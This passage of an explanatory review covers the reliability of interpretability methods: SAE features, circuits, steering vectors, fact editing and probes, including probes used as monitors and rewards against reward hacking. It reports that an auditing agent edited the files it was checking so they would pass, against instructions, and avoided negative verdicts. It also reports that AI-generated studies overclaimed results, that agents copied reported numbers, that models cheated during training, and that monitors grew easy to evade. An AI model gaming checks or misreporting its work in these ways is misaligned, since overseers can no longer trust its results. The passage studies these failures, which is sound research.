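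However, the unstable features were fairly reproducible as a group, because together they occupied much the same subspace (all combinations of a set of directions in activation space) in each SAE. The seed seems to affect how an SAE divides this subspace into features more than which subspace it finds.

This is a good defence of SAEs as a way of describing activations, but it doesn't justify a claim about an unstable feature. If a team names one such feature and builds an explanation on it, another team's SAE may divide the same region differently and have no feature that fits the name. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a list of the features the model uses.

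*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, a 2025 position paper, argues that SAE designers should aim directly for agreement between training runs and treat it as an essential criterion. It reports a consistency score of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs with suitable design choices. That score is an average similarity between matched features, so it doesn't mean that 80% of the features were shared.

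### Circuits that depend on the sample

Finding a circuit involves no SAE training, but the result can still change with the sample of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied a widely used method called EAP-IG, short for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. It scores each connection in the network by how much the output would change if a researcher patched in the value from an altered prompt:

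score = output with the connection patched − original output

To compute this exactly, researchers have to run the model separately for every connection and every prompt. The simpler method, EAP, estimates it in far fewer runs as

score ≈ (patched value − original value) × slope

where the slope is how fast the output changes as the connection's value changes. A slope measured at one point can mislead, so EAP-IG averages it over several points between the original and the altered prompt. Researchers then average the scores over all the prompts and keep the highest-scoring connections as the circuit.

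Méloux and colleagues first computed exact scores for GPT-2 Small. A connection's score typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average. This variation may be real, since a connection can matter more in some prompts than in others. With the EAP estimates, the variation was often larger than the average, so much of it came from the method.

They then tested how much this affects the final circuit. They resampled the prompts 100 times, each time drawing at random from the original set so that some prompts appeared twice or more and others not at all. To compare two circuits, they used the Jaccard index,

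J = (connections in both circuits) / (connections in either circuit)

If two circuits have 20 connections each and share 14, they have 26 distinct connections between them and score 14/26, or about 0.54. Across three models and three simple language tasks, the average score was 0.56 for resampled prompts and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. Resampled prompts may score lower because a resampled set contains only about 63% of the distinct prompts in the original, which leaves less information to average over.

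The choice of settings could matter even more. On a year-completion task, two versions of EAP-IG produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections for a small Llama model. The circuits shared only three connections (a Jaccard index of 0.086), yet they disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 20% and 19% of prompts.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamplings. A weakness of the index is that it counts every connection equally. A circuit that scores 0.56 could keep the same important connections every time while the less important ones change, which would be a much better result than the score suggests. Certified circuits, which exclude the parts that depend most on individual examples, are one way to look for these stable connections.

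### An agent that re-runs the research

Peer reviewers rarely have time to run a paper's code, so they seldom discover problems of this kind. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) tests whether an AI agent can do it for them. The agent, MechEvalAgent, runs on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. It receives a study's plan, code, data and final report, together with a guide to the code, and then:

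1. compares the report with the plan and the recorded results, to see whether the conclusions follow
2. runs the code piece by piece and notes what fails
3. repeats the experiment in a fresh session without access to the report, so that it can't copy the answers
4. has a separate agent compare the new results with the old ones, allowing a difference of up to 5%
5. tries to confirm the finding on a new model or new data, with up to three attempts

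The agent answers a checklist of pass-or-fail questions. Each evaluation was run three times, and an item counted as a pass only if it passed all three times.

The test covered 30 pieces of interpretability research. Ten were AI-generated repeats of known studies, such as the one on indirect object identification. Another ten were AI-generated answers to open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. The last ten were code repositories by human researchers, including well-known work on locating and editing facts in GPT models. Three human experts, all members of the team, filled in the same checklists, one expert per piece.

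The agent and the experts agreed on more than 80% of the items. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because most items passed, and two raters who each passed three-quarters of the items at random would agree about 63% of the time. A better sign is that agreement fell to about 45% on average for versions of the agent that couldn't run the code. The agent also found 67 of the 87 problems the experts had identified, plus 51 they had missed.

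More than 90% of the 30 pieces failed at least one check of reproducibility. Some of these checks are minor. Repetitive code counts as a failure, for example, and the agent and the experts agreed on that item only 30% to 40% of the time. Other failures were more serious:

- One AI-generated study claimed that its results "strongly supports" a circuit for indirect object identification, although the circuit's measured performance was −4.2% of the full model's.
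- In another, removing the supposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random parts.
- A human repository on erasing concepts from models lacked the code for its probes and for its tests against attacks, although the paper reported results for both.
- A human repository on how models track people's beliefs included a notebook file that wouldn't open.

In one of the AI-generated studies, an AI agent repeated a published study of how GPT-2 completes acronyms and reported a correlation of 0.66. It had used only the first 20 examples without saying so. MechEvalAgent followed the written instructions, used the full dataset, and got 0.72. Both numbers were calculated correctly, and the discrepancy came from the unstated rule for choosing examples, which the human expert who reviewed the same study had missed.

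The agent tended to avoid negative verdicts, and in early runs it sometimes edited the files it was checking to justify a pass, despite instructions not to, so the team had to restrict its access. The experts also caught 20 problems that the agent missed, such as a reported average that came from a single task. This evidence fits the team's proposal that agents run the code and people judge whether the conclusions make sense.

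### Cheap replication and cheap papers

Agents like this make checking much faster. Human experts often needed more than three hours to check a human-written repository, while MechEvalAgent took about one. But agents are still unreliable at reproducing research from start to finish. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four AI agents to reproduce one central result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. When a paper's code, data and weights were all available, the best agent reproduced 41% of the results. Without the weights the best rate was 27%, and without the code it was 15%.

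None of the four was among the strongest models available at the time, so these figures probably understate what AI can do. Failed attempts used only 29% of their allowed computing time on average, so lack of time wasn't the main obstacle. The most common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Agents have similar trouble outside machine learning. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested 10 agent configurations on 93 tasks from 12 research areas. The best configuration fully reproduced only 14% of the tasks, and checking the results was the weakest stage.

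For now, an agent's success is therefore much more informative than its failure. Suppose an agent reproduces 41% of sound results and 5% of unsound ones. A reader who starts 50% confident in a result should rise to 89% after a success, but fall only to 38% after a failure. This assumes the success is real. Salunkhe and colleagues had a separate model trace each reported number to the run that produced it, and gave a score of zero to any agent that had copied the number from the paper.

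Agents also make it easy to produce papers that look sound but aren't. Salunkhe and colleagues describe a benchmark of 45 manuscripts by six automated research systems. An automated reviewer accepted ten of them, but human reviewers identified fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews of those ten. In another study, AI reviewers gave AI-generated papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, while human reviewers gave the same papers 3.8.

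Interpretability is especially prone to this problem. An agent that has read about the circuit for indirect object identification knows what the conclusion should be, and can report it regardless of what its own experiment shows. *The Story is Not the Science* suggests that this may explain the "strongly supports" verdict on a circuit that didn't work. A reviewer with only the report would see a familiar and plausible result, so the best protection is to require code that another person or agent can run.

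### A minimum standard

These failures suggest four things to expect of any paper that makes claims about a model's internals.

An interpretability paper should come with its code, its prompts, the trained SAE or probe, the ratings behind any scores and the exact version of the model. If the model is closed, the team should repeat the main experiment on an open one and say which claims outsiders can't check.

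A team that presents a single SAE feature as a finding should retrain the SAE with several seeds and report how often the feature returns. A few runs support only a modest claim. If the feature reappears in all of four further runs, the 95% lower bound on its true reappearance rate is 47%, and if it reappears in all of nine, the bound is 72%. Retraining very large SAEs takes a lot of compute, but shorter training runs aren't a good substitute, because Ghosh and colleagues' results suggest that a feature may be missing simply because the SAE was trained on too little data.

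Researchers should report uncertainty intervals for their scores. For a circuit, this means resampling the prompts and reporting how much both the circuit and its faithfulness vary, which the fast methods make practical. A team that tried several settings should report the results for all of them.

A paper's examples should include a random sample, so that readers can estimate how typical they are. If a team draws 100 features at random and finds that 70 have accurate descriptions, the true share is probably between 61% and 79%. Readers can't estimate that share from the team's ten favourites.

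## Does steering a model show that it is understood?

A feature can reappear in every retrained SAE with the same description and still play no part in what the model does. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change it. If adding a direction for honesty makes a model more honest, the experiment shows that changing the direction can affect behaviour, which reading activations alone can't show, but it doesn't establish that the direction is how the model represents honesty.

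### Why intervene at all?

Suppose a probe can predict from one layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request. That layer may be causing the refusals, or an earlier layer may recognise dangerous topics and separately influence both the activations and the refusals. Both explanations predict the same correlation, so more observations of the same kind won't distinguish them. Researchers can distinguish them by changing the layer's activations while keeping the prompt the same, because only the first explanation predicts that refusals will change.

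Joshi and colleagues describe this using the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which has three rungs:

- association: do certain activations go together with refusal?
- intervention: does changing those activations change how often the model refuses?
- counterfactual: on this particular prompt, which the model answered, would it have refused if the activations had been different?

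Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one. Probes provide evidence on the bottom rung, and steering provides it on the middle one. A claim that a component was necessary for a particular answer is on the top rung, so steering alone can't establish it. Joshi and colleagues call a direction that reliably changes behaviour a "control handle", and distinguish it from a variable the model uses to represent a concept.

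Steering is still a real test, because a researcher who uses an explanation to predict the effect of an untried change can turn out to be wrong. Describing past activations doesn't carry that risk. Orgad and colleagues similarly argue that practical applications provide evidence that a finding reflects the model's behaviour and isn't an artefact of the analysis.

### How steering works

To steer a model, a researcher replaces the activations h at a chosen layer with

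h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector, a list of numbers as long as h, and α is a single number that sets the strength. At α = 0 the model runs as usual. Doubling α doubles the push, and a negative α pushes the opposite way.

The most common way to obtain v is to collect pairs of examples that differ in the behaviour of interest, such as an honest and a dishonest answer to the same question, and average the differences:

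v = average of [h(positive example) − h(negative example)]

A very small model shows why success doesn't identify the mechanism. Suppose the model has two activations, h = (h₁, h₂), and its output is w·h with w = (1, 0). The output is therefore just h₁, and h₂ has no effect. Adding the vector (1, 0) raises the output by 1. So does adding (1, 5), because 1 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 1. But the cosine similarity of these two vectors is

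1 / √(1² + 5²) ≈ 0.20

which means that they are nearly at right angles. The second vector lies mostly along a dimension that the output ignores.

Suppose that h₁ tracks honesty and h₂ tracks formality. A researcher who found the direction (1, 5) would see that it steers the model towards honesty, but most of the texts that score highest along it would be formal ones. The researcher would therefore be wrong to describe (1, 5) as the honesty direction, even though the steering result is correct.

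### Many vectors with similar effects

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, extend this argument to real models. For small pushes, steering changes the model's output by approximately

αJv

where J is a table of slopes that records how much each output score changes when each activation changes slightly. If some direction v₀ has no effect, so that Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv. Any multiple of v₀ will do as well, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect as v.

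The proof works only if such a v₀ exists, and a language model may not have one. A model computes tens of thousands of output scores from a few thousand activations, so every direction could affect at least one score. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, checked one point in GPT-2 Small and found no direction that leaves all later parts of the network unaffected. Venkatesh and Kurapath infer that the space of directions without effect is large because activations varied along only 57 to 139 directions over 200 prompts. But activations from 200 prompts can't vary along more than 199 directions in any model. And even if activations stay constant along a direction on ordinary text, pushing them along it may have a large effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't verified that the directions without variation are the same as those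 without effect.

Their experiments therefore matter more than the proof. They steered a Llama model and a Qwen model towards five traits, including formality and truthfulness, and had classifiers score the trait in the output. Adding random vectors at right angles to v changed the scores by an average of 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, where anything below 0.2 is usually considered negligible. They also extracted a second vector for each trait by a different method. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores never differed by more than 0.27 standard deviations.

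These results have two weaknesses. Two vectors that both had little effect on a trait would also count as equivalent. The outputs also differed in other respects. Venkatesh and Kurapath found that adding a perpendicular vector as long as v shifted the models' scores for possible next tokens by 54% to 105% as much as the original steering had. So the evidence is that many vectors look alike to someone who measures only the trait. That is still a problem when a paper's claim about what a vector represents rests only on such measurements, but Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that it is no objection to steering as a way to change behaviour.

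### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Researchers met a similar gap between explanation and control before most of this work, when they tried to edit facts in a model's weights. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching:

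1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record its activations.
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", so that the model can no longer answer. In their example, this reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.
3. Restore the original activations at a few neighbouring layers, and measure how much of the probability comes back.

In causal tracing, the layers that restore most of the correct answer's probability carry the information. ROME, an editing method, changes the weights of one layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. Its designers used causal tracing to choose that layer. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, an edit should work best at the layers where that fact's tracing effect is strongest.

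Hase and colleagues found no such relationship. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Part of the reason is that ROME worked almost everywhere. Its average success score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. They also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing did best with an edit that used the same noisy prompts as the tracing itself, but even then it explained only about 3% more of the variation in edit success.

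A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored where the researcher made the edit. Hase and colleagues' explanation is that tracing shows where the information is during normal operation, while editing shows where a change would be effective. They tested only simple facts in two older models, so other kinds of knowledge may behave differently, but their explanation doesn't depend on those details.

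### Patches that use a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues offered a mechanism that could explain such results. Their simplest example is a network with three internal activations. Given an input x, it computes (x, 0, x) and outputs

0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The output does not depend on h₁. It would change if h₂ changed, but h₂ is always 0, so that pathway is dormant. Only h₃ carries the input to the output.

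Suppose a researcher runs the network on the input 1 and patches in information from a run on the input 5. Patching h₃ changes the output to 5, as expected. But patching along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ also works. It raises both activations by 2, so the activations go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network never uses h₁ or h₂ to carry its input to the output. The patch works because the ignored activation h₁ differs between the two runs, and changing the dormant activation h₂ affects the output.

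Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the task of continuing "Ben gave the keys to" with "Anna". They patched between sentences that differed only in which name came first, and searched automatically for the direction with the greatest effect. In the MLP of layer 8, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task, they found a direction that reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that does not affect the MLP's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching the whole MLP activation increased the preference for the correct name by 8%, whereas it should have reduced the preference if the MLP carried the information.

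For comparison, they searched the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The three equivalent figures were 141%, 128% and 124%, where anything above 100% means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. They also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and still found a direction in it with a strong effect, so the search fails the kind of null test that saliency maps failed.

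This could explain the editing results. Makelov and colleagues showed that a ROME edit is roughly equivalent to an intervention along a single direction, and that the intervention had almost no effect once they removed the part of that direction that does not affect the output. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reproduced the main pattern in GPT-2 Small but objected to calling it an illusion produced by the search method, which they had developed. The patch in the MLP changed the model's predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a signal, so moving the model's preference about halfway is a large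 effect for one component. Wu and colleagues also criticised a separate experiment on facts for fitting and testing each direction on the same single pair.

Their third criticism is that removing the ignored part of a direction is a bad test, because it also rejects h₃ in the three-activation network. The removal leaves a shorter vector for h₃, and patching along it gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. If we rescale that vector to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues define a patch, the output is the full 5, but the misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment. So Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't pick out the good direction in this network, with or without rescaling.

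Both teams found that in GPT-2 Small the residual stream after layer 8 carries information about the order of the names, and that the MLP carries little or none. They disagree mainly about what to call the MLP result. Wu and colleagues regard it as an ordinary fact about how networks spread information over many activations. A reader who saw only the 46.7% would probably have drawn the wrong conclusion, and the result for the whole MLP would have corrected it. Anyone who reports a patch along one direction should therefore also report the effect of patching the whole component.

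### Steering that fails or reverses

Even as a means of control, steering is less reliable than average results suggest. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested it on a Llama 2 and a Qwen 1.5 model, using 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour. For each question, they measured how much the model preferred the answer that showed the behaviour at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, then fitted a straight line to the results. The slope is positive if steering works as intended and negative if it has the opposite effect.

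If the slope is +3 on 60% of questions and −1 on the other 40%, the average is +1.4, which looks like success even though steering backfires on the 40%. Tan and colleagues found that in several of their datasets almost half the questions had negative slopes.

Some of the variation depended on which answer was the target, rather than on the behaviour. In some datasets, the models were easier to steer when the target answer was option A or "Yes", even though the examples used to build the vectors were balanced between the answer options. A vector labelled with a behaviour may therefore partly encode the format of the answer. The vectors transferred fairly well to prompts with added instructions, but on average they worked less well than on the original prompts.

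More recent work has looked for the causes. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) traces failure mainly to disagreement among the examples. Since v is an average of differences, one can measure how closely each difference points in the same direction as v:

agreement = average of cos(dᵢ, v)

where dᵢ is the difference for the i-th pair of examples. Steering tends to work when agreement is high. When the differences point in many directions, their average may not resemble any of them. Variation in the size of the differences mattered much less.

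*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorted the prompts on which steering failed into four types. The most common type made up 30% to 90% of failures, depending on the kind of task. In these failures, the prompt's activations pointed away from the steering direction. The paper takes this to mean that the model doesn't encode the concept for that prompt, but the activations would look the same if the model encoded it along a different direction. In another 10% to 27% of failures, the model was unusually sensitive to small disturbances, a condition under which steering had almost no effect.

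A steering vector that has the opposite effect on some inputs is an unreliable engineering tool. The reversals are also evidence against the claim that the vector represents a concept. If a direction represented agreeing with the user, steering along it shouldn't make the model disagree on half the questions.

### Understanding without control, and control without understanding

Researchers can understand part of a model and still fail to steer it, just as astronomers can predict an eclipse to the second but can't prevent it. A researcher might correctly identify how a model represents a patient's age but be unable to change that representation without disrupting other computations that use the same activations. Or the model might store the age in several places, so that overwriting one copy leaves the output unchanged.

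Causal tracing may be a real example. Hase and colleagues conclude that it doesn't show which layer to edit, not that it is wrong about where information is. It had also identified the last token of the subject (the "le" of "Space Needle") as important, and edits there do work better on average than edits at other tokens. So the same explanation helped in choosing which token to edit, but not which layer.

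Control without understanding is even more common. Dog breeders changed the size and temperament of dogs long before anyone knew about genes. A user who writes "answer formally" changes a model's style without knowing anything about its activations, and a developer can do the same by fine-tuning it on formal text. Orgad and colleagues report that in the AxBench comparison, prompting and fine-tuning often steered models better than methods based on the models' internals. Steering vectors don't require much understanding either, because a researcher can compute one from a list of examples without any theory of how the model works.

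### What good evidence from steering looks like

Steering can succeed without a correct explanation, so it supports an explanation only if the explanation predicts something that would otherwise be surprising. It isn't very surprising that a vector built from honest and dishonest answers makes answers more honest, because the researcher built it to do that. A prediction about something that wasn't used to build the intervention is a better test. For example, if an edit has really made the model believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the model should also change its answer about which river is nearest to the tower. Makelov and colleagues cite studies in which edits often failed to carry over to related facts like this.

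A stronger push should also have a larger effect, and a push in the opposite direction should reverse the effect. Tan and colleagues' slope measures this relationship for each input. A single strong push, like the one that produced *Golden Gate Claude*, is weaker evidence because the model may never reach such a state without steering.

A graded response alone wouldn't distinguish (1, 0) from (1, 5) in the model with two activations, since both raise the output in proportion to α. But if the model had a second output that depended only on h₂, adding (1, 5) would raise that output by 5, while adding (1, 0) wouldn't change it. So a researcher who claims that a vector represents honesty should also check that steering with it leaves formality, accuracy and performance on unrelated tasks roughly unchanged.

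Finally, researchers need to compare a steering direction with random ones, because any strong enough push will change a model's output somehow. They usually use random directions of the same length. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) point out in *SteerCheck* that equal length doesn't guarantee an equal disturbance, because a model responds more strongly to some directions than to others. They therefore scaled every direction to change the model's predictions on neutral text by about the same amount.

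They applied this to a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic (less inclined to tell users what they want to hear). They set the thresholds in advance and compared the vector with 320 directions of each of three kinds. The first kind was completely random. The second was a random combination of the eight directions along which activations vary most. The third was built from the same pairs of examples as the real vector, but with the positive member of each pair chosen at random. The real vector had an average effect of 4.23.

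| Comparison directions | Effect that 95% of them stayed below | Number that beat the vector | Share with a cosine of at least 0.5 to the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Random within the eight main directions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 8% |
| Rebuilt with random labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25% |

The vector passed the first two comparisons and narrowly failed the third when judged by average effect. Beating completely random directions is easy, because nearly all of them are close to a right angle with the vector. The failure against the rebuilt directions is hard to interpret because many of them were similar to the vector, including all four that beat it, which had cosines above 0.80. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how similar the comparison directions are to the vector alongside the test result.

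Their other checks were also mixed. Reversing the vector reversed the effect, to −3.90. But on the questions where steering worked worst, the vector moved the model the wrong way and did not do significantly better than any of the three kinds of comparison direction. The full set of tests can be passed, since a vector that made models continue English text in French passed all of them in both Qwen3-14B and a DeepSeek model. When Luo and colleagues tried the vectors against sycophancy on new questions, the preference shift carried over only in Qwen, and accuracy did not improve reliably in any model. For Qwen, they could fairly say that their vector shifts the model's preferences away from flattery on average, but not that it makes the model's answers more accurate.

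## Do internal methods control or monitor models better than simpler ones?

Luo and colleagues compared their steering vectors with random directions, which is a good way to test whether a direction matters. But a developer who wants a less sycophantic chatbot needs a comparison with realistic alternatives, such as writing "don't flatter the user" in the prompt or fine-tuning the model on honest replies. Reading or changing a model's activations is worthwhile only if it works better than these alternatives, costs less, or does something they can't.

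### Choosing a fair baseline

In their checklist for researchers, Orgad and colleagues require a method to outperform standard baselines such as prompting and fine-tuning without damaging the model's other abilities. Medical researchers follow a similar rule when they test a new drug against the best existing treatment instead of a placebo.

The best existing way to change what a model does is usually prompting or fine-tuning. To detect something in a conversation, a developer can search for keywords, train a classifier on word counts, or ask a second language model to read the text.

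Probes complicate the comparison between internal and simpler methods because they are both. They read activations, but they are so simple that researchers use them as the baseline for SAEs. If an SAE does worse than a probe, that is a reason to read activations with simpler tools, but it doesn't justify ignoring activations.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) give another reason for such comparisons in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Researchers have no known list of the model's concepts to check SAE features against, but features that match those concepts should help with some practical task that is hard to fake.

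### Steering towards a topic

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison of steering methods. It used two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and tested 500 concepts at each of two layers per model. The concepts came from published labels of SAE features. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 replies that included the concept, and 72 of the Gemma model's ordinary replies served as counterexamples.

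In the steering test, each method had to make the model bring up the concept while it answered an unrelated request. A language model judged how well the reply incorporated the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent English, giving 0, 1 or 2 for each. The overall score is the harmonic mean

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

and is zero if any part is zero. Suppose that a user asks for a bread recipe and the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge. A fluent essay about the bridge with no recipe gets 2, 0 and 2, so its overall score is 0. A fluent recipe with a half-hearted mention of the bridge gets 1, 2 and 2, for a score of 1.5. For the methods that add a vector, Wu and colleagues chose the best strength for each concept on half of the requests and tested it on the other half.

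The detection test measured how well each method separated texts that contain the concept from texts that don't. Some texts were deliberately hard, such as those that used a related word in a different sense. The score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 is guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
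| LoReFT, which trains a small edit to the activations | 0.741 | not tested |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 | not tested |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, which trains one direction to detect and steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
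| SAE feature chosen with the training examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | not applicable | 0.914 |

Prompting scored highest on the steering test, and its lead was bigger on the larger model. At the earlier of the two layers, ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues designed, scored 0.633 on the smaller model, compared with 0.698 for prompting. On the larger model, ReFT-r1 scored 0.630 and prompting scored 1.075. With every method, stronger steering also made the models follow instructions less well.

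Wu and colleagues count the second-best method, LoReFT, as fine-tuning, but it works by changing activations. Orgad and colleagues note that interpretability findings inspired this family of methods. Interpretability research may therefore have contributed more to steering by inspiring a better way of fine-tuning than through vectors that researchers add by hand.

The two columns also show that a method's detection score is a poor guide to how well it steers. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. Using the training examples to choose SAE features raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered their steering score.

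One objection to the ranking is that developers train chat models to follow instructions, so prompting should do best when the task is to mention a topic. A developer has no reason to give up that advantage, but the ranking may not hold for other tasks. For example, users can sometimes use a jailbreak to get a model to ignore its instructions, and the main AxBench test didn't include such attempts.

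### Better labels for SAE features

Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels partly explain the SAEs' low scores. Automatic labels tend to describe single words and miss more abstract concepts, so a feature may fail to produce its labelled concept because the label is wrong.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried to fix this with better labels. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". For every SAE feature in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, they measured how well the feature's activity predicted each tag. They then dropped features that seemed to have little effect on the model's output and kept the 50 best feature-tag matches. Steering with these features nearly matched LoRA's score on AxBench but scored below prompting.

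This shows that some SAE features steer much better than AxBench suggested, but the test was also easier. AxBench tests how well each method steers towards a given concept. Jørgensen and Hansen searched all the combinations of features and tags for the best ones, so in effect the SAE's best features determined which concepts were tested. That doesn't help someone who needs the model to talk about baseball if the SAE's best features are about cooking. Their LoRA score also comes from AxBench, which used different concepts. Because the new labels come from posts that people had tagged, the method loses the SAE's advantage of needing no labelled examples.

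### SAEs against plain probes

SAEs may be poorly suited to steering. Kantamneni and colleagues chose a task that should suit SAEs better, training classifiers on activations when the data are poor. If a few interpretable features capture a concept, a classifier restricted to those features should be less affected by poor data than one that can use every activation.

They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question such as whether a headline made the front page. Their main experiments used the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and they repeated the core ones on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. To build an SAE probe, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. The baselines were five standard classifiers, including logistic regression, trained directly on the model's activations.

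A team that tries many SAEs and reports whichever does best on the test data can easily beat the baselines by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose methods as a practitioner would have to, without seeing the test data. For each dataset, they picked the classifier that did best on separate validation data and recorded its test score. They did this once with only the baselines and once with SAE probes added. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. An extra option can lower the test score if it does best on the validation data by chance.

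The researchers also tested harder conditions, cutting the training data to as few as two examples, making one class as rare as 5%, and mislabelling up to half of the examples. On average, SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions. On eight datasets where the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance because they were in another language, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

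Readable features did help the researchers find out what had gone wrong. One probe had to detect the phrase "living room", but one of its eight features was about objects and materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature improved the probe's score on the altered texts by 0.024. The researchers also used SAEs to find spurious patterns and mislabelled data, but they could get similar results with simpler methods. The same team had been more favourable to SAEs in an earlier post, and in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* they call the later results "substantially more negative".

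In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported a similar failure on a safety task. They trained detectors of harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on new kinds of jailbreak. Detectors built on SAE features did worse than linear probes, which the team described as "really good and cheap". Because of this and parallel work, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority for the time being. This decision doesn't rule out other uses of SAEs, and Kantamneni and colleagues likewise say that SAEs may still be useful for tasks they didn't test.

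### Probes as monitors

Probes need little extra compute because they read activations the model already computes. A linear probe adds a few thousand multiplications per token to a model that already performs billions. Having a second language model read every conversation takes far more compute. According to Booth's TIME article *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, Anthropic already uses probes to flag potential trouble before an answer reaches the user.

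Internal methods have a much smaller advantage in accuracy. In the AxBench detection test, the best internal method scored 0.942, a language model that read the text scored 0.929, and word counts scored 0.914. Word counts may have done so well partly because one model wrote the positive training examples and another wrote the negative ones, so a classifier could learn from differences in style. Even so, the test is little evidence that activations contain much that the text doesn't.

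A probe adds nothing when the text already shows the behaviour. *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a LessWrong post, describes a model that learned to cheat on a task by copying a value from the prompt. A probe detected the cheating almost perfectly, but anyone reading the answer could do the same, as could a one-line text search.

Probes can also stop working as the model changes. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) first tried simple probes that read only the last token or averaged over the whole reply. Both were very sensitive to reply length and became easy to evade as replies grew longer during training. The paper then switched to a probe that learns which tokens to attend to, which takes more work to build than a difference of averages.

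The case for reading activations is stronger when the text may not reveal the answer, for example when a developer suspects that a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. Orgad and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of activations during a safety audit of Claude as interpretability that led to concrete, tested action. But an audit of one model has no control group, so it can't show how much the auditors would have found without the activations.

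### Using a probe's reading as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for good results, which also rewards any cheating that produces them, known as reward hacking. The reward could in principle include a probe that detects this cheating. In February 2026, *Features as Rewards* reported that rewards from probes reduced a model's hallucinations (false statements it makes up). In November, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to cheating, sycophancy and harmful replies. Both papers are from Goodfire, which rents its interpretability tools to other AI companies.

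For the cheating experiment, they trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, on arithmetic puzzles in which it has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave only a range that contained the target. A separate file contained the target itself, and the instructions told the model not to open it. A correct solution on the n-th attempt earned

reward = 0.8 + 0.2/n

and a failure earned nothing. The researchers then subtracted a penalty based on a probe for cheating:

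adjusted reward = reward − 0.4 × s

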